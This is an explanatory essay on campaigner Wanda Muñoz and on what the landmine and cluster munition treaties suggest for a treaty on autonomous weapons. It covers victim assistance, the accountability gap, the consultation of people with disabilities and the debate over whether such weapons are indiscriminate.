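# Wanda Muñoz on what the landmine and cluster munition treaties teach about autonomous weapons

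## Who is Wanda Muñoz, and what is the argument from earlier treaties?

Wanda Muñoz is a Mexican consultant and campaigner who has spent about two decades working on the rights of people with disabilities and on help for the victims of war. Muñoz worked on the treaties against anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions before joining the campaign for a third treaty, on weapons that select their own targets, which specialists call autonomous weapon systems and campaigners call killer robots. Muñoz and several co-authors argue that the two older treaties hold lessons for the new one.

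### From landmine survivors to autonomous weapons

Muñoz describes this career in *Meet Wanda Muñoz, Mexico*, a Nobel Women's Initiative interview from the COVID-19 period. The work began fifteen years before the interview, in about 2005, with projects that helped people with disabilities, particularly landmine victims, to claim their rights. Those victims included women and children. "They were not combatants," Muñoz says, and gives this as the reason for taking up disarmament as well as assistance. Husbands often left the injured women to raise the children alone.

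The landmine treaty, the Ottawa Convention of 1997, already existed by then, so Muñoz worked on putting it into practice. Muñoz also joined the campaign for a cluster munition treaty, which did not exist yet, aiming to get strong provisions on victim assistance into the text, covering medical care, rehabilitation, psychological support, and economic and social inclusion. The Nobel Women's Initiative credits Muñoz with contributing to those provisions.

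This difference affects how much weight to give Muñoz's testimony. *The risks of autonomous weapons* (Díaz Figueroa, Henao Orozco and colleagues, 2022), of which Muñoz is the fourth author, describes what survivors did in both negotiations. According to a footnote, this account draws on the experience of Jesús Martínez, a mine survivor from El Salvador and one of Muñoz's three co-authors, who took part in both. Muñoz herself has experience only of the cluster munition talks.

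Muñoz then joined the Human Security Network in Latin America and the Caribbean (SEHLAC, from its Spanish initials), whose members are human rights professionals and civil society organisations. SEHLAC belongs to Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons. The A+ Alliance's undated profile, *Wanda Muñoz*, puts the start of this work in 2017. In Serna, Muñoz and colleagues' *Activismo en la cuestión de los SAALs*, a collection of activists' testimonies, Muñoz describes the daily work of lobbying the foreign ministry and legislators, talking to students about the companies they might one day work for, and exchanging ideas with artificial intelligence (AI) researchers. Muñoz also sat on a working group meant to keep the campaign from reproducing racism, sexism and prejudice against disabled people.

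From 2020 to 2022 Muñoz was one of Mexico's experts in the responsible AI working group of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body. Muñoz's more recent work is mostly about AI policy in general. In August 2024 Muñoz and eight co-authors proposed a national AI policy for Mexico in *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* (Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues, 2024). Its biographical note describes Muñoz as an independent consultant on gender equality, human rights and AI, a member of a feminist AI research network and of UNESCO's Women for Ethical AI platform, and still an activist on autonomy in weapons.

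### What an autonomous weapon is, and what the two treaties ban

Díaz Figueroa and colleagues take their definition of an autonomous weapon system from a May 2021 position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. The paper's Spanish title is *Posición del CICR sobre los sistemas de armas autónomos*. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person activates or launches the weapon, which then starts a strike by itself when sensor information from its surroundings fits a generalised "target profile". The user does not choose the specific target, and does not know exactly when or where the force will land.

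The definition covers a drone that circles over a district and dives at anything with the outline of a tank, but not one that an operator steers onto a truck by video link. An anti-personnel mine nearly fits too, since someone lays it and whoever later steps on it, soldier or child, sets it off. That similarity is probably part of the appeal of the landmine comparison.

Muñoz uses a different definition in the interview and the 2024 policy paper, where autonomous weapons are weapons that select and attack targets without *meaningful human control*. Campaigners use this term for the degree of human judgement over force that they want a treaty to guarantee. Their definition covers only weapons that lack this control, so it leads almost directly to a ban on all of them. The Red Cross definition also covers systems that select their own targets while a person keeps adequate control in some other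 way, such as by limiting where and for how long they operate. A treaty based on that definition needs rules for the systems it permits as well as bans on the rest.

Muñoz works in the tradition of humanitarian disarmament. In *Humanitarian Disarmament*, a short guide by practitioners, Docherty, Pytlak and colleagues (2023) define its purpose as protecting the security and well-being of people rather than of states. Older arms control mostly tried to keep rival powers in balance, whereas humanitarian disarmament tries to prevent the injuries weapons cause, through prohibitions and restrictions, and to repair the damage by helping victims and clearing contaminated land. Governments, international organisations, campaign groups and survivors typically work closely together on this, inside or outside the United Nations. Docherty and colleagues trace the approach to the landmine negotiations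 of the 1990s.

The Ottawa Convention, also called the Mine Ban Treaty, covers mines designed to explode when a person touches them or comes near. States adopted it in 1997 and it took effect on 1 March 1999. Its members may not use, produce, stockpile or transfer these mines. They must also destroy the stocks they hold and clear the ground they have mined.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008 and in force since 1 August 2010, places the same prohibitions on weapons that scatter dozens or hundreds of small explosives over a wide area. Many of these explosives fail to go off on landing and lie in the ground like mines for months or years. As under the mine treaty, members must destroy their stocks and clear the land, and both treaties include commitments to help victims. Both ban a kind of object outright and bind only the states that join them.

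### The texts and their authors

Muñoz published most of the case with co-authors, so it is hard to say what Muñoz alone believes. In the interview, Muñoz speaks alone but mentions the landmine and cluster munition treaties only as biography. The arguments based on those treaties are in the co-authored papers.

The earliest of these is *Los riegos de las armas autónomas* (the title misprints *riesgos*, "risks"), published by SEHLAC in 2020. Muñoz wrote it with Mariana Díaz, a Mexican lawyer who specialises in gender and disability. They appeal to the record of Latin American governments and ask them to take the lead again. Latin America declared itself free of nuclear weapons in the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, and in 2010 Central America became the first region in the world free of anti-personnel mines. Latin American states also helped negotiate the cluster munition treaty, and some led the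 negotiations.

They also explain why countries that are not building such weapons should worry about them. Police forces could buy them. Criminal groups could obtain them, since a Mexican foreign minister estimated that 2.2 per cent of the arms sold in the United States end up in Mexico. Border forces could use them against migrants, and they note that people have already called for anti-personnel mines along the Mexico-United States border. A companion SEHLAC paper explains the technical vocabulary. In 2021 the pair followed up with an English-language SEHLAC paper under nearly the same title and a chapter in a Colombian university's book on disability and armed conflict.

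Muñoz makes the argument most fully in *The risks of autonomous weapons*, an article she wrote with Díaz Figueroa (the same Mariana Díaz), Martínez and Anderson Henao Orozco, a blind Colombian social worker and researcher. Martínez and Henao Orozco also contributed to the 2020 paper. The article appeared online on 7 November 2022 and in print in 2023, in an issue of the *International Review of the Red Cross* on people with disabilities in armed conflict. Muñoz and her co-authors paid for the work themselves, with a contribution from Stop Killer Robots. The article is openly a work of advocacy, and the Red Cross does not necessarily endorse its views.

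Most of the article is about disability. It starts with bias in civilian AI, then discusses violence by soldiers and police against disabled people, the effects of remote warfare, and how hard it is for victims to get justice. The two treaties come up late, as evidence of what survivors can achieve in a negotiation.

### The argument in four premises

None of these texts sets out the argument from the treaties step by step. Pieced together from them, it has four premises.

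1. *States should judge a weapon by the harm it does to people.* This is the founding idea of humanitarian disarmament, and in the interview it is Muñoz's own reason for entering the field. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already points the same way. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and it forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military advantage. Muñoz holds that nobody can program a machine to respect these rules. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues add that the harm would fall unevenly. A deaf person cannot obey a shouted warning, and a system might take a wheelchair or an unexpected movement for a threat. They cite a 2018 test of commercial face-analysis software with error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, against at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. (The software was guessing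 gender, which is some distance from choosing a target.) From all this they conclude that autonomous weapons may be indiscriminate by nature, as mines and cluster munitions are.

2. *The people most at risk should help to decide.* Díaz Figueroa and colleagues rest this partly on law. Article 4(3) of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a UN treaty of 2006, obliges states to consult disabled people on decisions that concern them. They rest it partly on experience too, since survivors had a hand in both earlier treaties. And they suspect that states find it easy to call new rules unnecessary when they expect others to be on the receiving end.

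3. *States should act before the casualties mount.* On this point the older treaties serve as a warning more than a model, because mines and cluster munitions had injured a great many people before governments banned them. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues want the law on autonomous weapons to come first. They name Australia, South Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the countries that have called negotiations premature. Their answer is that the effects of remote warfare already allow a fair guess. In Yemen, survivors of drone attacks have described constant fear, children too frightened to go to school, and in some cases suicide. The authors admit that they cannot know whether the weapons in those attacks were fully autonomous. They expect autonomous ones to do at least as much damage to mental health.

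4. *If one forum is blocked, willing states should negotiate in another.* Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework treaty of 1980 whose members decide by consensus, so that a few objectors can hold up the rest. By September 2022, Díaz Figueroa and colleagues counted 83 states in favour of a binding instrument and no concrete step towards one. They urged committed countries to start again in "some other forum", without saying which. By 2024 Ricaurte and colleagues had a place in mind. They blamed the deadlock on a small group of highly militarised countries and asked Mexico to push for negotiations in the UN General Assembly.

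The landmine and cluster munition treaties are the obvious precedents for the fourth premise, since states negotiated both outside the CCW. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues use the treaties to show what survivors can contribute, but do not cite them when calling for a new forum. They base that call on the CCW's lack of results. Docherty and colleagues come closer to connecting the treaties with a change of forum. They present negotiation outside the UN as a normal option in humanitarian disarmament and advise supporters of a new treaty to look beyond the CCW.

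The 2022 article therefore calls for a treaty that combines prohibitions with regulations to guarantee meaningful human control over the use of force. Such a treaty would be more complicated than either of its models. It would also be more complicated than the 2020 proposal by Muñoz and Díaz, which was only to ban fully autonomous weapons through a new treaty and national laws.

The article does not say which systems the treaty should prohibit and which it should regulate, but Docherty and colleagues do. Their division is the closest Muñoz's allies come to a detailed plan. Under their proposal, the treaty would ban systems that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, as well as any system that targets people. All other autonomous weapons would remain legal, under rules to ensure that a human keeps meaningful control of them.

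The instrument would also have to be legally binding. South Korea and the Netherlands promote a separate initiative on responsible military AI, based on declarations and political commitments. Ricaurte and colleagues think Mexico should stay active in it, but they point out that such commitments create no legal obligations and give victims no way to obtain reparation.

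## What do the treaties owe to victims, and could a new treaty do the same?

The landmine and cluster munition treaties both oblige states to help people injured by these weapons, but neither obliges the attacker to compensate them. The cluster munition treaty, which came eleven years after the landmine treaty, places a much firmer duty on a different set of states.

### From Article 6(3) to Article 5

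Article 6(3) of the Ottawa Convention, part of an article on international cooperation, requires each member "in a position to do so" to provide assistance for the care and rehabilitation of mine victims and for their social and economic reintegration. The treaty has no test for when a state is in such a position, so in practice each government decides for itself. It also does not define "victim" or specify what a heavily mined country must do for its own injured citizens. Members partly filled this gap at their 2004 review conference in Nairobi, where they accepted that each state is responsible for the survivors on its territory. They have repeated this in later action plans, which are not legally binding.

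Article 5 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions starts from the affected country instead. Each member with victims "in areas under its jurisdiction or control" must adequately provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support, suited to the victims' age and gender, and must provide for their social and economic inclusion. Poor states get no exemption. What triggers the duty is where the victims are, and it makes no difference who dropped the bomb. Article 5 also sets out how a government should go about it:

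- *Needs.* The government assesses what victims need and makes every effort to collect reliable data on them.
- *Plan and budget.* It draws up a national plan with a budget and time frames, and passes any laws that the plan requires. The work should fit into the country's existing disability, development and human rights programmes, so a separate scheme for cluster munition victims is not the aim.
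- *Money.* It takes steps to raise funds at home and abroad.
- *Focal point.* It names someone within government to coordinate the work, which gives survivors and donors a door to knock on.
- *Equal treatment.* It may not discriminate among cluster munition victims, or between them and people whose injuries or disabilities have other causes. Someone who lost a leg to a bomblet gets no priority over someone who lost one to a mine, or in a car crash. Only need can justify a difference.
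- *Consultation.* It closely consults victims and their organisations and actively involves them. (Survivors had lobbied for the article themselves.)

Article 7 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions requires members to report every year on how they are assisting victims. The Ottawa Convention doesn't require reports on victim assistance.

Article 2 defines victims broadly. They include people who have been killed or have suffered physical or psychological injury, economic loss, "social marginalisation" or serious damage to the enjoyment of their rights, as well as affected families and communities. The widow of a farmer killed by a cluster munition is a victim under this definition, and so arguably is a village that cannot use its fields. According to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Victim assistance* page, the treaty's preamble acknowledges that experience with the mine treaty and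 the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities influenced these provisions. The disability convention's influence shows in the equal treatment clause, which makes much more sense as disability policy than as a privilege for victims of one weapon.

It is hard to say how much of this is Muñoz's work. The Nobel Women's Initiative credits Muñoz only in general terms, without naming any clause or wording. A footnote by Díaz Figueroa and colleagues, based partly on Muñoz's experience of the Oslo Process, describes survivors' contributions as fundamental to Article 5 and to the inclusion of victim assistance throughout the treaty. So Muñoz's own account gives the main credit to survivors.

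### How the duties have worked

Casualties are rising under both treaties. Mines and other unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, a five-year high, according to the Landmine Monitor figures in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). About 84 per cent of them were civilians. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the British mine clearance charity MAG, puts the increase on 2024 at 10 per cent and the share of children at half. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, the third-highest total since monitoring began in 2010, and 87 per cent of them were civilians, according to the Cluster Munition Monitor figures in the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026).

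The treaties place these duties on the affected state, so they give nothing to victims whose government has not joined, and many of these people live in such countries. Myanmar had 1,891 of the mine casualties and Syria had 1,602, together just over half of the world total, and neither country belongs to the Ottawa Convention. Most of the cluster munition casualties were in Ukraine, which has not joined the cluster munition treaty.

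Mines Action Canada, summarising the 2026 Cluster Munition Monitor, reports that member states' work on dedicated policy frameworks did not improve victims' access to services. Conflict, displacement, damaged health systems and shrinking aid all hindered progress. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *CMC Statement on Victim Assistance* (2025) adds that existing services tend to be in towns, leaving survivors in remote areas without them. The coalition, made up of campaign groups, wants the treaty's members to spend more of their own money on permanent national systems and donors to commit to long-term support.

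Landmine Monitor (2025) put donor contributions to victim assistance at only 5 per cent of all mine action funding, after they fell by almost a quarter in 2024. Humanity & Inclusion's *Civilian Casualties Remain Alarmingly High as Use of Landmines Spreads* gives total international funding for that year as $761 million. If the 5 per cent applies to that total, victim assistance received about $38 million worldwide.

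Then in 2025 the United States froze its funding for the whole sector. According to UN News (2025), mine action programmes in Afghanistan, Iraq, Yemen, Colombia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe shut down. DanChurchAid reports that national and international funding for all work on cluster munitions, including clearance, came to about $116 million in 2025.

Laos has joined the cluster munition treaty and has the full Article 5 duty to assist victims. But Mines Action Canada notes that the country's main multi-year victim assistance project closed when the United States cut the budget of USAID, its aid agency. The services depended on a donor with no treaty obligation to fund them, because the United States has never joined the treaty.

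Members have done far better on other duties. A 2026 review conference paper from the Convention on Cluster Munitions reports that they have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. Stockpile destruction has an eight-year deadline, and the remaining munitions can be counted. Article 5 has no end date, and its duty to assist victims "adequately" is hard to enforce. Some of the difference is probably unavoidable, since a person who loses a leg at nine will need new prostheses for decades. These figures can't show how survivors would have fared without the article, but they suggest that a firm legal duty produces plans and reports much more reliably than clinics.

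### The accountability gap and the Kabul strike

Díaz Figueroa and colleagues focus instead on justice for victims, which means holding someone to account and obtaining a remedy and reparation. Disabled people rarely get any of these after violations of the law of war. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues cite research by the Geneva Academy, an institute for humanitarian law and human rights, which found that courts and inquiries systematically excluded disabled victims. They expect autonomous weapons to make matters worse for everyone, and for disabled people most of all.

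Their reasons are mainly legal. They rely on a 2015 Human Rights Watch report by Bonnie Docherty, which considered whether a victim could hold operators, commanders, programmers or manufacturers responsible. Docherty concluded that all of them would probably escape liability, because neither criminal nor civil law guarantees that they can be held to account. The article adds that if nobody can predict what a system will do or explain afterwards why it did it, investigators will struggle to trace a violation to a person or even to a state. It cites researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who describe decisions spread over "a complex web of human and artificial agents". This problem is also part of the article's answer to readers who point out that human soldiers are biased too, since a biased soldier can at least stand trial.

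Their example of what already happens to victims is a 2021 US Air Force strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, including seven children and an aid worker. The air force's inspector-general called it an "honest mistake" and blamed errors of execution and poor communication. The Pentagon disciplined nobody. It said it was looking at "condolence payments" for the surviving relatives, who were still waiting when the authors wrote.

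The Kabul case is good evidence that victims of remote warfare seldom get justice, but it cannot confirm that autonomy would make things worse. That claim rests on the legal and technical reasoning. People chose the target in Kabul, and the Pentagon knew who they were. The families faced a decision not to punish a mistake, rather than an inability to find the person responsible. Still, the two problems would probably compound each other, because an officer who trusted a tested and approved system has an even better case for an honest mistake than one who misread a video feed.

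### An injury without a culprit

Díaz Figueroa and colleagues do not connect this gap with Article 5, but the article is relevant because it applies regardless of who was at fault for an injury. The following argument is inferred from the treaty's text and is not Muñoz's.

Suppose a market trader lives in a country that has joined a treaty on autonomous weapons with its own version of Article 5. A foreign army sends an autonomous drone to find and attack military vehicles near the trader's town. The drone misidentifies the trader's van as one and strikes it, and the trader loses a leg. The commander used an approved system within its limits, the programmers met their specification, and nobody can work out why the software misidentified the van.

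A war crimes prosecutor would usually have to prove intent, and nobody intended this. A civil suit against the foreign army in the trader's own courts would probably fail, because states generally have immunity for what their forces do in war. International law holds a state responsible for the actions of its armed forces, whichever soldier is to blame. But that only helps the trader if the attack was unlawful, and the attacker holds most of the evidence. Some attacks that injure civilians are lawful and create no duty of reparation.

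If an Article 5 duty were in force, the trader's own government would have to act without waiting for any of this. It would owe the trader surgery, a prosthesis and its replacements, psychological support, and help returning to work or finding other work. The trader's children would also count as victims. The duty would depend only on whether the weapon caused the harm and whether the trader is in an area that the government controls.

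The first of those questions could be hard to answer. A cluster bomb leaves recognisable debris, but a drone's wreckage may not show whether it chose its own target or followed an operator, since two otherwise identical drones may differ only in a software setting. The equal treatment clause helps a lot here. If the government must treat people according to need, whatever injured them, the trader gets the same prosthesis in either case, and the doubt matters mostly for the statistics.

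Nobody would go to prison or lose a command for what happened to the trader. The attacking state would pay nothing and would not have to admit anything or explain what went wrong. In law, assistance differs from reparation, which acknowledges a wrong and comes from the party that did it. Victims who want that acknowledgement may take little comfort from a rehabilitation programme run by their own health ministry. A treaty that offered only assistance would not narrow the accountability gap.

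### Who pays

The obvious objection to such a duty is that the attacked state, whose hospitals may be in ruins, has to pay for treating injuries the attacker caused. This could be especially unfair with autonomous weapons, because rich armies will probably buy the most advanced systems and may use them in poorer countries. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues expect people in the global South to be among the first to suffer the effects, though they do not discuss who should pay for care.

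Article 6 of the cluster munition treaty gives every member the right to seek and receive assistance. It also requires members "in a position to do so", a phrase taken from the Ottawa Convention, to help affected states carry out Article 5. The drafters made the affected state's duty firm but left the donors' duty about as weak as it was in 1997, so the cuts since 2024 are unsurprising when budgets are tight. It still makes sense to put the first duty on the affected state, because it runs the hospitals and schools that victims use, and an injured person cannot wait for two governments to settle who was to blame.

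The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, also requires affected states to assist victims, but under Article 7(6) a member that has used or tested nuclear weapons has a responsibility to help affected members too. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so none has yet had to help under this clause. The clause would be a better model than Article 6 for a treaty on autonomous weapons if some of the states that use those weapons were willing to join, but it might also give them another reason to stay out.

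### Has anyone asked for it?

Muñoz worked to get victim assistance into the cluster munition treaty, but neither the 2022 article nor the Nobel Women's Initiative interview demands it for autonomous weapons. The article cites victim assistance as an achievement of survivors and treats reparation as a serious problem, but leaves both out of its outline of a new treaty. Victim assistance is not part of Stop Killer Robots' headline demand either. In the CCW, the chair's working draft of May 2025 covered the definition of an autonomous weapon, prohibited uses, human control and responsibility. It had no article on victim assistance, though later drafts may differ.

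One likely reason for the silence is that campaigners want this treaty before there are many victims, and provisions for prostheses seem out of place in a campaign to prevent the injuries. The CCW does not rule out a clause on assisting victims. Its 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war already asks states "in a position to do so" to provide for the care, rehabilitation and reintegration of victims.

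A treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and permits others would have to specify whether someone injured by a permitted system in a lawful attack counts as a victim. This question did not arise under the older treaties. The cluster munition treaty, for example, prohibits any use by its members, so every victim is the victim of a banned weapon. Going by Article 5 of that treaty, the injured person should count, because the article is based only on injury and need. Military powers might well resist this, since it would create a duty of care towards people injured by weapons that the new treaty allows them to use.

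## Why should survivors and people with disabilities help write the rules?

People injured by cluster munitions did much to shape Article 5 of the cluster munition treaty. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues want survivors and disabled people to have the same kind of influence over a treaty on autonomous weapons. They base their case on the record of the earlier talks, disability law, and, least convincingly, a prediction about how the weapons would behave.

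### What survivors did in the earlier talks

A footnote in the article, based on Martínez's and Muñoz's own experience, lists what survivors did. They described what the weapons had done to men, women, girls and boys in their communities, and pressed foreign ministries to negotiate a strong text. They promoted national and regional conferences on the harm to human rights and the economy, and campaigned in public for governments to negotiate and ratify the bans. They also helped other victims in affected communities and warned people of the danger, and they drew on this work when lobbying.

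Díaz Figueroa and colleagues quote two outside accounts that support part of this. In *Unacceptable Harm* (2009), a history of the cluster munition treaty written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, John Borrie says survivors had an "especially powerful effect on even the most hardened and cynical delegates". In *Meeting the Challenge* (2010), Human Rights Watch describes both moving testimony and skilled lobbying on particular provisions, including the duty to assist victims and an absolute ban. Human Rights Watch is not a neutral source, because it helped lead the campaign for the treaty, and Borrie probably had less of a stake.

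Both passages are about the Oslo Process, and neither covers the regional conferences or the public campaigning. For those, and for most of what survivors did in the Ottawa Process, the evidence is the memory of people who took part. (On the mine treaty the footnotes point to a 1998 chapter about the Landmine Survivors Network by Jerry White and Ken Rutherford, who founded it.)

It is also hard to say how much difference survivors made. They took part in both negotiations, but the mine treaty's clause on victim assistance was vague, while the cluster munition treaty's was detailed. Survivors' lobbying probably mattered a lot, but by 2008 campaigners also had eleven years' experience of the weaker clause and could draw on the disability convention.

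### The right to be consulted, and what delegations miss

The article's legal argument rests on Article 4(3) of the disability convention, which requires states to consult disabled people, through their representative organisations, on decisions that concern them. The convention has 192 parties, so nearly every government at the autonomous weapons talks has accepted this duty. The United States has signed but not ratified it.

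Article 11 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities strengthens the case that a weapons treaty is a decision that concerns disabled people, because it requires "all necessary measures" to protect them in situations of risk, including armed conflict. The committee that monitors the convention went further in its General Comment No. 9, released in advance form on 7 October 2026. According to the Disability Rights and Disarmament Initiative's *News and Developments* (2026), the committee linked Article 11 to disarmament and asked states to incorporate the convention into how they carry out and review disarmament treaties. The initiative, an academic project based in Canada, had campaigned for that reading.

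General comments carry authority but do not bind states. The committee's examples range from landmines to nuclear weapons but do not include autonomous weapons, which do not yet have their own treaty. Article 4(3) binds each government separately, so a disability organisation in Mexico has a good claim to be consulted by the Mexican foreign ministry, but it is less clear that the article entitles anyone to speak at the talks in Geneva.

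Díaz Figueroa and colleagues also make a practical case. Delegations, they think, know too little about the people most at risk (disabled people, and civilians in the global South and in current conflicts) to write good rules for them. Their evidence is mostly about human beings with guns:

- In Cameroon, soldiers shot dead a 43-year-old man with intellectual and hearing impairments because he did not answer their questions, according to Human Rights Watch.
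- In Jerusalem, Israeli police killed an autistic Palestinian man on his way to an educational institution, allegedly because he did not react as they expected.
- In Gaza in 2014, the Israeli military warned of bombings by telephone and by leaflets dropped from the air. A network of disability organisations reported that the warnings reached disabled people less well than others. It counted 23 disabled people killed and about 50 injured.

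These cases show how badly things go when an armed person expects a standard response and doesn't get one. A diplomat would probably think of the wheelchair user without any help. The same diplomat might not think of a colour-blind person who misreads a warning light, or of someone with spasticity whose fingerprints a scanner cannot take. (The authors have heard from people whom banks turned away because of failed biometric checks.)

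Díaz Figueroa and colleagues reject the engineers' likely solution of adding more disabled people to the training data. Following Meredith Whittaker and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research group, they argue that because disability does not fit into fixed categories, a larger data set will still miss people. They want disabled people's organisations present when states decide whether to allow a given use of the technology at all, a bigger role than supplying examples to a developer.

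### Who has spoken since 2019

Díaz Figueroa and colleagues found that no organisation of disabled people, including survivors' groups, had spoken at the CCW talks from at least 2019 to September 2022. They also found no sign that governments had consulted such organisations at home.

Much of the change since then has happened in New York, in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Lord recalls giving the first statement there on disability and disarmament in October 2024 (*In Our Own Right*, 2025). Campaigners have returned each October, and 75 organisations and individuals endorsed the 2026 statement. That year the committee adopted 70 resolutions and decisions. Three of them mentioned disability, a record according to the Disability Rights and Disarmament Initiative.

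Stop Killer Robots, which has hundreds of members, has also gained three that come to the subject mainly through disability rights: the Iraqi Alliance for Disability, the Alliance for Peace and Disability Rights in Pakistan and, since October 2026, the initiative.

The talks on autonomous weapons show much less sign of change. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists the speakers at two days of UN meetings in New York in May 2025. They include SEHLAC, Muñoz's network, which spoke in three sessions, but no organisation of disabled people. In September 2026 the CCW's members met in Geneva to prepare for their review conference. The machine transcript of their session on autonomous weapons, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, shows four observers speaking: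 the Red Cross, the human rights group Maat for Peace, a youth initiative on humanitarian law and an institute that advises on negotiation.

A disability organisation may have spoken during the 30 days that the CCW's expert group met between 2024 and 2026, but the initiative's news page has no entry for it, even though the page lists single mentions of disability in UN resolutions. The initiative's founders were still asking for access in June 2026. In *Disability Rights, Autonomous Weapons, and Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Howard and Bernasky (2026) called on states to open the remaining CCW meetings to disabled people's organisations and to give disability its own agenda item in any treaty negotiation.

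Governments can raise the general problem of bias without help from survivors and people with disabilities, but they easily leave out disability itself. In September 2026, the expert group agreed a non-binding set of elements for a possible instrument. Norway welcomed its reference to reducing bias, while Mexico had wanted firmer provisions. Howard and Bernasky quote a 2025 General Assembly resolution on military AI that names gender, race, age and "social aspects" as areas where biased data could do harm, and they ask states to add disability.

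Lack of money, poor accessibility and politics keep many organisations away. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting unless other states accepted limits on observers. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that the meeting went ahead informally.

### A ban before there are victims

Mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons all had victims by the time states negotiated the bans. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues raise this objection themselves and accept that autonomous weapons are different in this respect. They reply that disabled people and war survivors have relevant experience whatever the weapon, and that they have a right to be heard anyway. They think this right matters even more if the weapon will probably harm disabled people most.

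That is a good reason to include these people, but it does not show that they could have the effect Borrie described. Delegates in the Oslo Process heard from people who had lost limbs to the weapon under discussion. A mine survivor can tell a conference on autonomous weapons what an explosion does to a body and a family's income, but can't describe being picked out by a machine. A deaf person can explain why a machine might misjudge them. This is useful expert evidence, though it probably moves a cynical delegate less than testimony from someone the weapon has injured.

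In the landmine and cluster munition talks, survivors were often disabled, so one person could speak from both experiences. In the debate on autonomous weapons, survivors and people with disabilities are distinct groups, but the article tends to treat them as one.

Mines Action Canada, an ally in the campaign, takes two lessons from the mine treaty: states should not wait for thousands of casualties, and survivors should take part. These lessons conflict, because a ban that comes early enough leaves few survivors to take part. The group accepts this tradeoff. It notes that states took almost 72 years after Hiroshima to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and concludes that banning a weapon is much easier before anyone uses it.

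One very slow case doesn't prove that. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is better evidence, since states agreed to ban those weapons before armies had used them in battle. But armies had invested much less in blinding lasers than they now have in autonomy.

### Is a treaty premature?

Díaz Figueroa and colleagues respond to governments that call negotiations premature by pointing to remote warfare. They rely mainly on testimony that Baraa Shiban and Camilla Molyneux collected from survivors of drone attacks in Yemen. Besides fear and suicides, mothers described insomnia and depression in their young children, and women reported more miscarriages, which they blamed on the stress.

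Much of this distress came from not knowing when an attack would come or whom it would hit. Autonomous weapons would hardly reduce that uncertainty, since even their users would not know exactly. So the authors reasonably expect at least as much psychological harm. They also assume that disabled people would suffer more than others, but Shiban and Molyneux did not document disabled people's experience.

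The testimony has a more basic limit as an argument for this treaty, because it counts against armed drones in general. People in Yemen feared the drones overhead, and a human operator choosing each target would not have reassured them much. A treaty that guaranteed meaningful human control could still allow the same drones.

The objection has also changed since 2022. At the September 2026 meeting, Singapore warned that a "premature" treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and operate these weapons did not join. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that the weapons could reduce harm. Evidence from Yemen cannot show whether the major powers would join a treaty, and it is little help in judging whether a machine would hit fewer civilians than a soldier.

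By August 2026, over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). They included 66 of the CCW's 128 members, just over half.

Autonomous weapons are also no longer hypothetical. In 2022, Díaz Figueroa and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet used them on a large scale. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls them "already a reality" and describes their development and use as widespread. Ireland told the September meeting that such systems were appearing more and more on the battlefield.

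Harm from autonomous weapons is much harder to document than their use. The best-known early case is from Libya, where a UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces had hunted retreating fighters with drones and other weapons, including a type that could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that this type had killed anybody while operating without the link. Since wreckage often can't show who or what chose the target, somebody may already have survived an attack by an autonomous weapon without knowing that it was autonomous. There are probably victims by now, but campaigners would struggle to find them and bring them to a conference, as they brought people injured by cluster munitions.

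### Are autonomous weapons indiscriminate by nature?

Díaz Figueroa and colleagues compare autonomous weapons to mines and cluster munitions because autonomous weapons have biases and cannot recognise disabled people. Under the law of armed conflict, a weapon is indiscriminate if nobody can direct it at a specific military target, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires. An anti-personnel mine does badly on both counts because it goes off no matter who triggers it and can stay live for decades.

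A sensor system does distinguish civilians from fighters, but it makes errors that depend on its design and on where people use it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system wrongly marks as fighters 10 per cent of civilians who use wheelchairs or crutches and 1 per cent of other civilians. In a district of 1,000 civilians, 20 of whom use wheelchairs or crutches, it would wrongly mark two of the 20 and about ten of the other 980. Wheelchair and crutch users would be 2 per cent of the civilians but about a sixth of those wrongly marked.

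That would be grossly unfair, and the weapon might well be unlawful, but the fault would be different from a mine's. Unlike a mine, a biased system does distinguish between people, but less accurately for some than for others. Engineers can also at least try to reduce bias, so a state that wants these weapons can promise a better version.

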